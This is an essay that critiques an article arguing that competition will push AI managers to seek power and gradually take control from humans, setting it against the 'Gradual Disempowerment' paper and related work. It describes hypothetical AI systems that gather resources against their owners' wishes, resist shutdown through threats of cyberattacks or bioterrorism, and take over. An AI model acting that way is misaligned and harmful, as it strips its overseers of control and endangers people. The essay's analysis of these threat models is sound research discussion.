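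The part about competition is more convincing, and other researchers have since developed it in much more detail. But the article's evidence is weak. Its main example, the 2010 stock market "flash crash", shows that algorithms can act too fast for humans to oversee for a few minutes, but it doesn't show that people lose control permanently.

### The argument step by step

1. AI managers and strategists will outperform human ones. AI does not have to be smarter than people for this, because it can make copies of itself, work without rest and decide faster.
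2. Companies that refuse to use AI managers will lose to those that do. Political parties face the same pressure, first in targeting voters and later in writing policy platforms and choosing candidates.
3. People will give these systems open-ended goals such as "increase sales". Power makes almost any such goal easier to reach, so the systems will gather resources and influence. This is called power-seeking.
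4. Control will pass to AI bit by bit, much as Hitler and Putin came to power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it.
5. Switching the systems off will become hard, because AI can recruit human allies or threaten cyberattacks and bioterrorism.
6. Humans could then die out as a side effect. Eisenpress compares them to the Tecopa pupfish, which went extinct because people wanted its hot springs for a resort, not because anyone wanted to kill it.

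Eisenpress concludes that people, unlike the pupfish, can still choose, and that they must "prove more powerful AI will be safe and beneficial before we create it".

### The flash crash

Eisenpress says trading programs erased $1 trillion in share value almost instantly in the 2010 flash crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) also puts the sell-off at $1 trillion. But the main fall took about 13 minutes, and prices were nearly back to normal less than half an hour later.

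Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account at length. On the afternoon of 6 May, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

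This rule could speed up the selling even as the price fell and buyers disappeared. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If volume rose to 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first but later sold aggressively. By 2:45 p.m., buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

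An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and risen 6.4% in the next 23.

People played a larger part in the crash than Eisenpress suggests. The mutual fund company chose both to sell and to use a program that ignored the price. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance of orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

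Regulators did not lose control either. Five weeks later the SEC (2010) approved rules that pause trading in certain stocks when their price moves 10% or more in five minutes. In 2012 it approved broader limits on sudden price swings, as Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012) describe in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*. The crash therefore supports Eisenpress's narrow point that algorithms can move too fast for human oversight, but it is poor evidence of a lasting transfer of power. It fits the larger argument in one respect, because the new rules restricted automated trading but did not return trading to people.

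### The AI chief executive

To show that companies have started handing decisions to AI, Eisenpress mentions an unnamed company that appointed an AI as its chief executive. This was probably NetDragon, a Chinese online gaming company. In August 2022 it made an AI-powered virtual character called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, according to Meta-Guide's *NetDragon's Four Year Experiment with Tang Yu as China's Only Virtual CEO*. Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, describes Tang Yu discussing problems with staff in the United States and Russia.

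Tang Yu's job title is weak evidence of power. The example would support Eisenpress if Tang Yu made important decisions that human managers could not easily overrule, but the appointment alone does not show this. NetDragon (2024) later announced that Tang Yu had won an award as China's best virtual employee, which sounds more like publicity than a transfer of control. If Tang Yu is still China's only virtual chief executive after four years, as Meta-Guide's title states, rival companies have not felt forced to copy the idea.

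That does not refute the argument about competition, because a company can keep a human in the top job while AI makes more and more of the decisions. AI is more likely to gain power this way than by being appointed as a virtual boss, and the change would be much harder to notice.

### Open-ended goals and power-seeking

A system told to increase sales, rather than to sell 1,000 bicycles by Friday, is never finished. A bigger budget, more customer data or friendlier regulations would always help it sell more. The same is true of systems told to win elections or raise profits, so systems with very different goals could all end up seeking money and influence. Eisenpress is right that they could do this without feelings or consciousness.

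However, the argument shows only that power would be useful. Whether a system seeks it also depends on how developers trained it, what it can do and what limits its owner sets. A sales system that requests a larger advertising budget also seeks resources, but its owner can refuse. The danger starts when a system gets resources in ways its owner would forbid, or acts to keep them when the owner wants them back.

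As evidence, Eisenpress cites experiments in which AI systems learned to grab resources in a simulated world, although they were not initially programmed to do so. The article does not name the experiments or describe how they worked. If resources help a player win a simulated game and training rewards winning, it is not surprising that a system learns to collect them. Such a result supports the basic logic of the argument, but reveals little about AI in a company, where managers, competitors and laws would constrain it. The GPT-4 trading experiment in Eisenpress's other article does not provide the missing evidence, because it did not involve power-seeking.

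### The comparison with elected dictators

Hitler is an awkward example of a gradual takeover because he became chancellor at the end of January 1933 and could make laws without parliament by late March. Putin is a better example because he weakened independent institutions over many years.

A more serious problem is that a dictator is one person trying to gain power, while in Eisenpress's scenario rival companies and parties use separate AI systems with conflicting goals. One company's sales system gains nothing when a competitor's grows stronger. For AI to take power, either one system would have to get far ahead of the rest, or many would have to cooperate against people. Eisenpress does not explain how either would happen, and the statement that "nothing is stopping AI" from following the dictators' path leaves out owners, courts and rival systems.

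In another way, the comparison understates the danger. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that AI could do this work instead, which would remove a limit that even totalitarian governments have faced.

### A version without power-seeking

Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, almost a year after Eisenpress's article. That July, they presented a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They share Eisenpress's premise that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI, but their argument does not depend on AI systems seeking power, working together or disobeying anyone.

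The central claim is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of American GDP goes to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. This gives people influence, because they can strike or shop elsewhere. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their wages and much of their influence as workers and customers.

Governments similarly depend on people for taxes, military service and administration. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens. This is a better analogy than Hitler or Putin, because nobody has to plan a takeover for the state to have less reason to do what its citizens want.

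Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to produce a growing share of culture, which would weaken people's ability to agree on a response.

This version also explains better why people might not switch the systems off. Eisenpress relies on AI making threats, and writes that it "can already design novel bio-weapons", although the companion article's example of weapon design involved toxic chemicals. Kulveit and colleagues' argument works without threats, because a company that gave up its AI managers would lose business and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also explain in more detail how people could die out. AI-run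 industries might outbid people for land and energy until food and other necessities became unaffordable.

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Eisenpress, and there is no evidence that the article influenced them. FLI later interviewed one of them, David Duvenaud, for its podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

The idea is older than both works. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure. Kulveit and colleagues also quote his warning that training could produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. This warning is close to Eisenpress's argument about power-seeking, while the slow-rolling catastrophe resembles the later paper. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a gradual handover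 driven by competition, in which automated companies trade mainly with each other and stop depending on people.

### Objections and replies

#### Human owners

Competition between AI systems may still serve the people who own them. If an AI manager doubles a company's profits, the shareholders get the money and can replace the manager. Tyler Cowen, the economist whose view of civilisation's future Eisenpress discussed in 2021, made a similar argument in response to Kulveit and colleagues. He expected cheap AI to spread widely among human owners and rival systems to keep each other in check, and he saw no real argument that enough of these systems would collude against people.

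The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes Cowen and replies that the paper's argument does not depend on collusion. Owners who insist on approving every decision will be slower than those who let their systems act alone, so competition will favor giving up control. This answers the point about collusion, but it assumes that less supervision is always an advantage, which may not be true if unsupervised systems make mistakes that lead to lawsuits or drive customers away. Cowen's objection is stronger against Eisenpress's article, in which AI systems actively take power, because it is unclear how competing systems would come to do so together.

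Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control. No person or group has planned the course of history, but thezvi answers that human choices have still shaped it, because every powerful institution needed many people to cooperate. AI could remove the need for that cooperation.

#### Whether losing power is bad

Other critics doubt that disempowerment must be harmful. Aristocrats lost much of their power during the industrial revolution, but many did not become poorer, and most other people gained. Humans might similarly live on property and investments, as retired people do, while AI does most of the work. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains would count too.

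How people fare depends largely on whether they keep their wealth. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal capital and reinvest all their earnings, with people getting 5% a year and AI systems 10%. After 30 years, the human share falls from half to about a fifth, although people are more than four times richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs. If people instead earned 10% by letting AI manage their investments, their share would not fall.

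The retirement comparison is weakest on law. Retired people keep their savings because courts and police protect them, and the people who run those institutions expect to grow old themselves. If AI does most of the work of courts and police, and the state no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes, the state has less reason to protect their property. People could lose power and still live comfortably, but if the comfort ended, they would have little power to restore their position.

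### Proof before creation

Eisenpress's closing demand puts the burden of proof on the developers of more powerful AI. It is stricter than the six-month pause in FLI's 2023 letter, since it has no end date. It is also hard to meet literally, because some tests can be run only after a system is built. Eisenpress does not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it.

Even a good test of each model would not cover the whole danger Eisenpress describes, because an AI manager could follow every instruction and still help its company drive out competitors that keep humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making individual systems do what their designers intend is not enough. They propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue. But they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps,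 and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

The strongest reason to act before more powerful AI exists is that its use may be harder to restrict afterwards. As thezvi argues, a pause in development requires AI developers and their governments to agree, while limits on use would have to bind every company and country that could gain by breaking them.
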